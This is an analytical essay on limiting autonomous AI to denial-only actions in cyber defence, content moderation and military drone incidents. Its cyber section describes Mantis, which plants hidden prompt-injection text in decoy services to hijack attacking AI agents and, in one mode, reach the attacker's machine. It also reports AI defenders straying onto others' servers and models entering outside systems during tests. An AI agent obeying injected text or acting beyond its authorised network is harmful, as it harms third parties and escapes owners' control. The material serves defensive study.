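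The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about when a loss of function counts as damage. Most would count it if the repair requires new physical parts, and some would also count it if the owner has to reinstall the operating system. The ICRC more broadly treats an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whatever the method. France said in 2019 that an operation is an attack if the system stops providing its service and the adversary has to act to restore it. Israel said in 2020 that an attack requires physical damage.

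| Test | Flood of traffic that ends by itself | Erased software that the owner must reinstall | Corrupted chip that the owner must replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical damage** (Israel) | No | No | Probably not |
| **New parts needed** (most Tallinn experts) | No | No | Yes |
| **Adversary must act to restore service** (France) | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Designed to disable** (ICRC) | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

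The choice of test greatly affects AI systems that only disable things. Under Israel's test, software that erased every computer in a civilian tax office would not be carrying out an attack if no physical harm could be expected. The ban on attacking civilian objects would then not protect the office, though armies would still have to give hospitals special protection and take constant care to spare civilians.

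Supporters of a narrow test can reply that a broad one would discourage armies from using cyber operations as a milder alternative to bombs. The French test seems the best compromise. It excludes brief interruptions but covers the loss of a service that people must then work to restore, and engineers can often predict which an operation will cause. None of these tests applies to ordinary cybercrime, which falls outside IHL.

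### AI defenders against AI attackers

The main reason to let AI defenders act alone is speed. In April 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, though with safeguards off, no active defenders and some extra starting access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, found that Astra solved 39 per cent of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

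If an attacking model can move between computers in seconds, a defender that waits for a person to approve each step may lose the network. This is a strong argument for letting the defender block traffic and isolate machines without approval, but a much weaker one for letting it act on somebody else's computer, because the emergency is usually over once the intruder is shut out. Floods of traffic are an exception, since they can fill the victim's internet connection before they reach its firewall. Even then, the victim can ask its internet provider to filter the traffic.

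AI attackers also have a weakness that human attackers lack, because they can mistake text they come across for instructions. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a defence that exploits this weakness through prompt injection. Mantis runs decoy services that look easy to break into. When an AI agent connects to one, the reply contains hidden text written to take over the agent's next decisions.

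Mantis can use this text in two ways. In passive mode, it keeps the agent busy with pointless tasks, which wastes the attacker's time and money. In active mode, it gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's own machine. In experiments, Mantis defeated the attacking agents more than 95 per cent of the time.

The passive mode stays inside the defender's network and easily fits the denial-only limit. The active mode is a hack-back, meaning the defender acts inside computers that belong to the attacker or to third parties. The CFAA covers intentionally causing damage by knowingly transmitting information or a command, as well as unauthorised access. So the argument that the attacker's own agent let the defender in looks weak if the defender then wrecks the machine. The agent may also be running on a hacked computer whose owner knows nothing about it.

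Later research has mostly stayed inside the defender's own network. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposes planting misleading text in the defender's files and services to hide valuable data from AI agents, or to expose or stall the agents. All these defences depend on models remaining easy to mislead. The Mantis researchers acknowledged that their defence would fail if attackers could train or adapt a model to ignore injected text, though they expected this to be difficult.

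An AI defender can also cross the boundary by accident. Raghavan and colleagues imagine one that has permission to scan and counterattack on its owner's network. An intruder takes over a network switch, and the agent follows the connection outwards and begins using its approved measures on a stranger's server. The agent's autonomy would not protect its owner from liability. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that agents in offensive operations could exceed their approved limits "at machine speed".

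An instruction to stay inside the network is not enough, since several models entered outside companies' systems during security tests in 2026. It is safer to enforce the boundary outside the model, with a gateway that blocks the agent from connecting to any address not on a list of those the owner controls. The list needs frequent updates because companies constantly rent and give up cloud computers, and an address a company used last week may now belong to someone else.

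### Should companies be allowed to hack back?

US law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), currently confines most private defenders to their own networks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies deploy defensive measures on their own systems but not against an attacker's infrastructure. Congress has twice declined to pass the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let victims enter other computers to disrupt an attack, but not to destroy other people's data. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* says Congress declined because of concerns about attribution, foreign policy and immunity.

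The idea returned in August 2025, when Representative David Schweikert proposed letters of marque against foreign cybercriminals. Governments once used these letters to license private ships to attack enemy vessels. The United States has issued none since the War of 1812, according to his office's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025).

Senator Mike Lee introduced a broader bill in July 2026. The *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* would let the president issue letters of marque commissioning private companies to "disrupt, degrade, seize, and repatriate" the foreign assets of anyone the president designates as a cyber threat. The companies would have to post a bond and keep a log for five years, and they could not knowingly act against Americans. The government could put up to 15 per cent of what they recover towards bounties, and nobody could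 sue them for acts that their letter expressly authorises. The bill does not explicitly ban injuring people, although the president could write a ban into each letter.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a narrower pilot programme under US Cyber Command, in which contractors could break into foreign systems but not disrupt or destroy anything there. Even that may be provocative. In Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026), Stanford researcher Herbert Lin compared it to North Korea digging a tunnel into South Korea without sending troops through. Kurt Sanger, a former Cyber Command lawyer, thought it was closer to a minor trespass.

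The White House went further in August without waiting for Congress. Its *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) set up a programme that lets vetted companies spy on foreign cybercriminal groups and disrupt or destroy their systems. One official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

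This rule is stricter than a denial-only limit because it covers likely deaths even when nobody aims at a person. Under it, the officials could not approve an operation that would probably shut down a hospital. But the rule is looser about property because it sets no similar limit there. A company could get approval to erase a gang's payroll as well as the server behind its attacks.

Supporters of private operations say the government has too few people. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argues that the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority groups while military hackers focus on other threats. In *America Wants to Hack the Planet* (2025), he supported private hacking in some circumstances, though he expected Schweikert's bill to fail. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that cybercrime costs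 the United States more than $20 billion a year and notes that some large companies have intelligence capabilities close to a state's.

Opponents worry most about hitting the wrong people and starting a cycle of retaliation. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* describes how each side can believe it is only defending itself while both launch new attacks. Something similar happened when the FBI disrupted a Chinese hacking operation known as Flax Typhoon. According to Raghavan and colleagues, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic, and gave up only once they realised whom they were attacking. A private company couldn't count on attackers to back off for the same reason. CSIS adds that companies fear violence against their staff, particularly from drug cartels.

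The White House programme also has practical problems. It relies on the CFAA's exception for law enforcement, but *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) points out that no court has decided whether this exception covers a company working for the government. The programme excludes groups that are part of a government or wholly under its direction, but officials will assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A company could therefore attack a foreign intelligence service by mistake, with official approval. In mid-October the government still had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

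The staff shortage is a good reason to bring in companies, but not to let them choose targets and profit from what they seize. Lee's bounties would reward hackers for finding the richest criminals, who may not be the most dangerous. The Sality operation and the many domain seizures since 2013 show how much companies can do with courts and police involved. In 2026, Google used a court order to take down dozens of domains behind IPIDEA, a network that routed traffic through other people's devices.

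CSIS suggests starting the White House programme with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, which would avoid disabling victims' computers. But money from past crimes is a tool of the next attack only if the gang is using it to pay for one. Under a denial-only limit, an AI system could therefore help trace most wallets but not aim to empty them.

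## Should automated content enforcement stop at posts and accounts?

A platform that removes a post is working on its own computers, so content enforcement mostly avoids the ownership problem that limits cyber defenders. The greater danger is that the software misclassifies an ordinary user as an adversary.

The adversaries include scam networks, state influence operations, extremist groups and people who sexually abuse children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of online child abuse in the United States, received more than 50,000 reports in 2025 of criminals blackmailing victims for money with sexual images, up from about 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) reports that the company removed 36 million pieces of content for child exploitation in a year, along with more than 4 million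 suspicious accounts.

The software that looks for adversaries also checks everyone else's posts. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain each moderation decision to the user and file a record of it. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion such records from the previous 180 days. The most common specific violations were unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information, which suggests that many of the users affected were sellers.

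### From warning labels to the police

Platforms can respond to a violation in at least eight ways, which run roughly from mild to severe.

| Measure | What the platform does | Denial or penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| **Label** | Adds a warning or context to a post | Denial |
| **Demote** | Shows the post to fewer people | Denial |
| **Remove** | Takes the post down | Denial |
| **Suspend** | Locks the account for a time | Denial, if the user broke the rules with that account |
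| **Ban permanently** | Closes the account, often deleting everything in it | Denial for an account that exists only for abuse, otherwise partly a penalty |
| **Withhold income** | Stops payments to the user | Denial for money the violating post would earn, a penalty for other earnings |
| **Name publicly** | Identifies the people or company behind a network | Penalty |
| **Refer to the police** | Sends the user's details and content to the authorities | Penalty |

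A permanent ban goes beyond denial when it takes away more than the user was using to break the rules. A week-old scam account has no other use, so closing it for good is only denial. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost much more in September 2026, when Meta closed her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts, including one for her dog, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Unless she had used each account to break the rules, Meta was excluding her and not just disabling a tool.

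Classifying all bans the same way would be simpler, but a better rule would let the AI system immediately stop an account from posting and sending messages, and require a person to approve deleting its contents or closing the owner's other accounts. The owner could download their data in the meantime. Classing every ban as denial, on the grounds that the platform owns the account, ignores the customers, photographs and contacts that the owner loses with it. If every ban were instead classed as a penalty because it can take away someone's income, software could not close millions of fake accounts without human approval.

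Even a short suspension can do serious damage. On 17 October 2026 Meta's automated systems suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that the organisers couldn't get back in for several hours. The suspension complied with the denial-only limit because its target was an account, and the lost publicity was a collateral effect.

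Publicly naming those behind a propaganda campaign should count as a penalty, even when it also helps people recognise the propaganda. In 2022 Meta attributed Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitated the websites of real newspapers, to two named Russian companies. The EU and the United States later imposed sanctions on both. An AI system could gather the evidence for such an attribution, but a false attribution could ruin a business, and a correction might reach few of the people who read the accusation.

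### When five flags out of six are wrong

Suppose users publish 10 million posts, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, break the rules. A classifier, software that checks posts for violations, catches 95 per cent of those 10,000 but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other posts.

Correct flags: 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500

Wrong flags: 0.005 × 9,990,000 = 49,950

Share of flags that are correct: 9,500 ÷ 59,450 ≈ 16%

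The errors outnumber the violations caught because there are 999 innocent posts for every violation. The platform could still truthfully advertise that its system classifies 99.5 per cent of posts correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

If each flag removes a post, the platform wrongly removes about 50,000 posts that broke no rule, or 5.3 for each violation it stops. That ratio would be far too high for mild insults, but it might be acceptable for videos of child abuse, provided users could get their posts back quickly.

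If the system instead reports each flagged post to the police, officers receive 49,950 reports about posts that broke no rule. They might search some of those people's homes, seize their phones or ask whether their children are safe with them, and no appeal can undo that. The police would also have to find the 9,500 real cases among the false ones. The German federal police received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024, so this one batch of posts would add more than a quarter of a year's tips.

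### How often platforms get it wrong

Platforms report much better results than 16 per cent. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports that eight large platforms filed under the DSA for the second half of 2025. Reported precision, the share of flags that were correct, ranged from 86 per cent for YouTube's user content to 99.8 per cent for X.

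A platform can raise its precision by acting only on content that its software rates as very likely to be a violation, but it then misses more violations. Facebook reported 96 per cent precision but caught only 52 per cent of violations. The US Virgin Islands has sued Meta over the same trade-off in advertising, accusing it of profiting from scam adverts that its algorithms block only when they rate fraud as highly certain, according to the OECD's *Meta Sued Over AI-Driven Scam Ads and Child Safety Failures* (2025).

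High precision still leaves many errors at this scale. In those six months, Facebook reported taking about 172 million actions in the EU on its own initiative, under its own terms. If 4 per cent were wrong, it made nearly 7 million mistakes.

Outsiders also need to check the platforms' figures, which is difficult. Global Dating Insights reports that later checks found 97.6 per cent of TikTok's automated decisions correct, an error rate of 2.4 per cent. But in the same half-year TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions after complaints, or roughly 2.8 per cent of the 259 million actions it took on its own initiative. The two counts may not cover the same decisions, but the reversal rate alone is higher than the error rate TikTok reported, and many users never complain.

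When users do appeal, platforms often reverse their decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated a rate of 39 per cent for the second half of 2025, with 46 per cent at TikTok and under 10 per cent at YouTube. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so these are not general error rates. A low rate may also mean that a platform rarely admits mistakes.

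Independent reviewers find that platforms remove content they should keep and keep content they should remove. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that it disagreed with 52 per cent of removals where it could see the content. It also disagreed with 63 per cent of decisions to leave reported content up, so a platform that simply removed less would fail more of the people who report abuse.

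Account suspensions are the hardest to check, although they can do the most damage. By March 2026, users had sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and over 5,000 fell within its remit. In most cases the platform didn't supply the content behind the suspension, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Platforms don't have to obey its rulings. The centre could properly review fewer than 150 suspensions, and it overturned 35 per cent of those. That sample is too small to tell how many of the millions of other suspensions were mistakes.

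### Teachers, a nurse and two fathers

TechRound reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC about Meta bans in 2025, amid a wave of complaints about false accusations of child sexual exploitation. Some feared that the police would get involved. A London student lost his income from digital art commissions and got his account back only after journalists intervened, according to Arise News. The AI Incident Database includes a children's intensive-care nurse in California whom Meta banned under its child sexual exploitation rules.

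In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts of Camille and Calvin Hanson, who taught English to nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception. It rejected their appeal a week later and told them it would delete everything. The New York Times reported the case, and 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) retold it in Chinese. Calvin Hanson compared the ban to someone closing a physical shop. Ault's appeal ended within minutes, and she could reach only chatbots afterwards. Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users can often appeal only through more AI.

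Meta says its newer AI tools make 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations. It also says its older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about. Both statements may be true, but it is hard to judge how accurate the newer tools are unless Meta also publishes how often the human reviewers were wrong. The Financial Times reported that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June.

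The worst errors lead to both a ban and a police report. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times described a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child abuse. Google reported him and closed his account, so he lost his email, his phone number and years of family photographs. Police obtained a warrant for his Google data and concluded that he had committed no crime. A father in Houston had a similar experience after a doctor asked for photographs of his son's infection, and the police cleared him too.

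Google refused to restore either account. It said the people who reviewed the San Francisco father's photographs had seen no rash or redness. So human review before a report doesn't guarantee a good decision, particularly when the reviewer sees an image without the medical conversation that explains it.

### Why closing accounts is not enough

The case for reporting users to the police is strongest for child abuse. When a platform deletes a photograph of abuse, the child may still be living with the person who took it. Closing the abuser's account doesn't stop the abuse, because the account is used to share the image, not to commit the abuse. Closing it without a report also discards evidence that might lead police to the child. Fraudsters whose accounts are closed can likewise keep their victims' money and open new accounts.

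Reports do help police find suspects and victims. The head of Germany's federal criminal police said that 75 per cent of leads end with officers identifying a suspect, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The European Commission also found in 2025 that voluntary scanning by platforms helps to identify and rescue victims. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against such scanning, replies in *Chat control evaluation report* that the same evaluation called the available data "insufficient" to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. Breyer is right that a count of reports cannot settle that question, but the gaps in the data are no reason to believe that reports are useless.

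The law requires platforms to report some suspected crimes. American companies must report suspected child abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking to NCMEC once they become aware of it. Under the DSA, a hosting company that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. A denial-only limit on automated enforcement doesn't conflict with these duties, because staff can make the reports.

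The quality of the reports is a bigger problem than their legality. German police received 205,728 tips in 2024, but only 106,353 described something criminally relevant under German law, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a summary from the interior ministry (BMI), the federal criminal police (BKA) and the child-abuse commissioner (UBSKM). The rest were not all false alarms, since an image can be illegal in America and legal in Germany. But officers still had to sort through them, and they passed only about 16,000 cases on to the German states.

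### Could people check every report?

One compromise is for AI to find suspected crimes and for people to decide which to report. Suppose a human reviewer in the earlier example confirms 95 per cent of the flagged posts that are real violations and 2 per cent of those that are innocent. The police would then receive 9,025 correct reports and 999 wrong ones, so 90 per cent would be correct instead of 16 per cent. A second check helps even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes.

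The industry could probably afford to have people review every report it sends to NCMEC. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies. At five minutes each, the companies' reports would take about 1.8 million hours to review. If reviewers could bear to look at such material for four hours a day, 220 days a year, the whole industry would need about 2,000 of them. At $100,000 each, they would cost $200 million, or about 0.1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

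That estimate covers only the reports that companies send. If reviewers also had to reject five false alarms for each real case, the industry would need about 12,000 people. The true number is probably much lower, because much of the material has circulated before. Platforms can recognise a known image by its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and NCMEC's analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share. Only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique, so a reviewer could judge a file once and let the software recognise the copies. New images, such as the medical photographs, need more care because no person has already judged them when the classifier flags them.

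Human review of every moderation decision would be far more expensive. The EU database receives about 21 million decisions on an average day, roughly the number of reports NCMEC receives in a year. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would occupy about 22,000 people every day for the EU alone. It therefore makes sense to let software remove posts and suspend accounts without approval, and to use human reviewers for referrals, permanent bans and appeals.

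Human review before a referral can also speed up an investigation. The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material* explains that American police need a warrant to open a tip if nobody at the company has looked at the content, and getting one can take days or weeks. Some American courts are less strict when the file matches a known image. Companies also send reports with too little information to act on. In more than 10 per cent of the industry's reports in 2025, NCMEC couldn't determine where the offence took place. More than a million reports came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected abuse images in training data and supplied no usable details about an offender or a victim.

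Companies might scan less if human review of each match created work for their staff. American law requires them to report the child sexual abuse material they find but not to look for it. When EU privacy rules first restricted scanning in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58 per cent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The EU's temporary exemption for scanning expired on 3 April 2026. A rule requiring human review should therefore come with public money or a duty to staff the reviews. Otherwise, the rule could leave more children unprotected.

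Some cases also can't wait in a queue. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent in 2025, about 145 a day. Software could move such cases to the front, and a small team working day and night could decide on them within minutes. Meta has shown it can provide fast human review under pressure. After Brazil's electoral court threatened it with daily fines in October 2026, the measures it listed included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts, according to Wallace.

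The reviewers also need enough information to disagree with the software. In the San Francisco case, that would have meant asking the father for an explanation before closing his account, unless there were signs that a child was in immediate danger. In a less clear case, the reviewer could refer the user and keep the account locked but intact, so the company could restore it if the police found no crime.

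## Does disabling equipment cause less escalation than harming people?

One of the main arguments for a denial-only limit is that states retaliate less forcefully when they lose equipment than when they lose people. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, contrasts two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

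### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

The two Turkish cases differ in many ways besides the crew, so Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, ran an experiment. In 2017 he recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four randomly chosen teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

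None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, a higher state of alert, a show of force, or fighter escorts for later drone flights. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes on Katunian targets, and two of them would also have sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

The pattern is unlikely to be luck, even though seven games is a very small sample. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever aircraft they lost, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group only once in 35 tries. The size of the effect is much less certain. If teams that lost a drone recommended strikes half the time, all four would still hold back about once in 16 tries.

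Players who lost a drone joked about it. One asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and the team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off". But most of the discussion was about consequences. The drone teams thought their loss was minor and feared that an airstrike would kill Katunians and start a war. They also worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that doing nothing would invite further attacks, and one team threatened to use force next time. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a harsher response, particularly from a state with few drones.

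Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so endangering a person seems to matter even if nobody dies. This fits Israel's behaviour in February 2018, when it reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences after Syria shot down an Israeli F-16 whose pilot survived.

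The players were all military planners on the American side, not the politicians who would make the final decision. Military Times reported that Lin-Greenberg hadn't run the study with foreign officers. It also reported that a retired Chinese officer had talked to him about drones and crewed aircraft much as Americans do, but one conversation is weak evidence. Even the United States has not always retaliated when its people were killed. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States mobilised a large force but never struck.

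Lin-Greenberg's experiment compared an uncrewed aircraft with a crewed one, but the denial-only limit would let an AI system shoot down either, because both are objects. His results are better evidence for a stricter rule that would allow AI systems to attack only uncrewed equipment.

### The strike that Trump called off

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. According to The Iran Primer, President Trump ordered strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries and then stopped them at the last minute. DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) reports his explanation that a general had told him 150 people could die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Trump also said that a crew aboard the drone would have made a "big, big difference".

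This is weaker support for the denial-only limit than it looks, because the American missiles would have been aimed at radars and missile batteries. Those are military by nature, so the limit would have let an AI system attack them, and the 150 deaths would have counted as collateral effects. Trump said he stopped the strike because of the number of people it would kill, which the limit does not restrict.

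The United States attacked Iranian computers instead. *US struck Iranian military computers* (DW, 2019) cites American newspapers and agencies for two accounts, one that the operation crippled computers controlling rocket and missile launches, and another that it hit an Iranian spy group that tracked ships in the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* (Nakishima and Sonne, 2019) later described the target as a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to find oil tankers. US Cyber Command had started preparing weeks earlier, before Iran shot down the drone, so the operation was not purely a response to that loss. But it damaged Iran's means of attack, as the airstrikes would have done, and nobody is known to have died.

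Iran says it drew the same distinction. A crewed American P-8 patrol plane was near enough to photograph the shootdown, and Janes quotes an Iranian commander as saying his forces spared it because they only wanted to send a warning. He said 35 people were aboard, several times the usual crew, so the rest of his account may also be unreliable.

The confrontation between the United States and Iran became much more violent after a rocket attack in Iraq killed a US contractor in December 2019. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it held responsible, and militia supporters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. On 3 January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in a drone strike. Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing US troops, and its air defences, on alert for a counterattack, mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176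 people. The contractor's death was not the only cause of the escalation, but the United States plainly considered more than the financial value of its losses.

### Drones over NATO territory

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members. Later that month three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) points out that NATO members typically try to shoot down Russian drones but intercepted the jets without firing.

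Three incidents in November 2026 also stopped short of fighting between Russia and NATO:

- **Lithuania:** NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone and failed, and pieces of a missile landed in Biržai district. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reported that the drone might have gone astray during a Ukrainian attack on Russia.
- **Poland:** Three Russian missiles entered Polish airspace on 20 November. According to B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026), NATO's members still disagreed at the start of December about whether to shoot down drones and missiles over Ukraine.
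- **Latvia:** The army launched an interceptor drone against an intruder on 27 November. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reported that the interceptor returned to its launch site, and that the army did not say where the intruder had come from or whether anyone had destroyed it.

These incidents are weaker evidence than the wargames. Russia has good reasons to avoid a war with NATO whatever it loses, and it can claim that a drone strayed. NATO members also hold back for reasons unrelated to escalation. In another case, UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace* reported that Polish commanders let a drone return to Ukraine after considering the safety of civilians below.

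Shooting down weapons can also calm a crisis by preventing the deaths that would provoke revenge. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them, and Israel responded with a small strike on an air-defence site near Isfahan. Israel would very likely have struck harder if the barrage had killed hundreds of Israelis.

### Do cyber operations replace force?

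Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen treat the 2019 cyber operation against Iran as an "off-ramp", an action that lets a leader respond to an attack without bombing anyone. Most of the cyber operations they recorded between rival states involved spying or disruption, and few led to a military response.

Public opinion seems to follow the same pattern. In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that caused similar damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against cyberattacks. This is evidence about the public pressure elected leaders would face, but it doesn't show what those leaders would do.

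Erica and Shawn Lonergan explain this restraint in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). The effects of a cyber operation are often temporary and uncertain. Attackers may also need months of secret work to get into a system, so a government that wants to hit back immediately may have nothing ready. The American operation against Iran was available in June 2019 only because Cyber Command had already done this work.

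AI could weaken that restraint. The models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks did in a single run what the Lonergans expected to take skilled people a long time. If governments can prepare a cyber operation in hours, more of them will have one ready during a crisis, and they may use it before tensions ease.

A cyber operation can also lead to more cyber operations. After Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's nuclear facilities, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, which American officials widely saw as retaliation. The response was not violent, but it made the websites harder to use for customers who had no part in the dispute. Military responses to hacking are rare. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

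### More incidents, each less dangerous

If shooting down a drone or disabling a server rarely leads to war, governments have less reason to hold back from doing it. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, accepts this and argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. He writes that they add "new rungs" to the escalation ladder, giving leaders options between doing nothing and risking a crew.

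*The Remote Revolution*, Vercesi's account of a talk he gave in February 2026, calls the two effects "escalation control", where the loss of a machine creates less pressure to retaliate, and "moral hazard", where leaders use force more readily because their own people are safe. The side shooting at the drone is also tempted to use force more readily. In one of Vercesi's surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening crewed jet.

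The Air and Space Power Centre (2026), the Australian air force's research centre, fears that uncrewed weapons are making it too easy to enter a conflict. One of its examples is the exchange between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when both sides carried out long-range strikes without sending crewed aircraft across the border. Dozens of people died in four days of fighting. Schleusener also cites Azerbaijan, which relied on drones in its 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. That war killed more than 6,000 people. Azerbaijan had other reasons to fight, and Turkish support, but drones let it attack Armenian positions at little risk to its own pilots.

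The total risk depends on how many incidents occur as well as on how dangerous each one is:

expected escalations = number of incidents × chance that each one escalates

The figures below are invented, since nobody has measured either quantity well. They assume that incidents are independent of one another.

| Incidents in a year | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations | Chance of at least one |
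|---|---|---|---|
| 10 involving crewed aircraft | 10% | 1.0 | 65% |
| 30 involving drones | 2% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 100 involving drones | 2% | 2.0 | 87% |

Each drone incident is one-fifth as likely to escalate as a crewed one, so drones reduce the expected number of escalations only if there are fewer than 50 incidents a year. If the officers in the survey behaved the same way in real encounters and shot down five times as many drones as jets, the risk from each shootdown would have to fall by more than 80 per cent to reduce the total risk. Seven wargames can't establish a drop of that size. Amer Alnajar's main criticism in his review of the book is that Lin-Greenberg never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a verdict on overall violence.

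The arithmetic treats all escalations as equally bad, so it overstates the harm of conflicts that start over drones if those are usually milder. It also leaves out the lives saved by sending drones instead of crews. Even so, it explains why a denial-only limit could have opposite effects in war and peace. In a war, both sides are already shooting, so an AI system's attacks on drones mostly replace attacks that would have killed people. In a peacetime standoff, the alternative is often to do nothing, so an AI system that can act without approval would add incidents that no officer would have ordered.

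### When the equipment is a nuclear warning system

Attacking certain machines could be more dangerous than killing soldiers. Early-warning radars and satellites detect missile launches, and command systems carry the orders to respond. James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy specialist, argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that many of these systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state might disable an early-warning satellite only to protect its conventional missiles from interception. But a state planning a nuclear attack would also want to disable the satellite first, so its owner could reasonably fear that a nuclear attack was coming.

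The United States and Russia have both warned that attacks on certain systems could lead to a nuclear response, whether or not anyone is killed. In 2018 the United States declared that it might consider such a response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning or command systems. Russia's 2020 doctrine similarly allows for a nuclear response to attacks on sites whose loss would undermine its ability to retaliate with nuclear forces.

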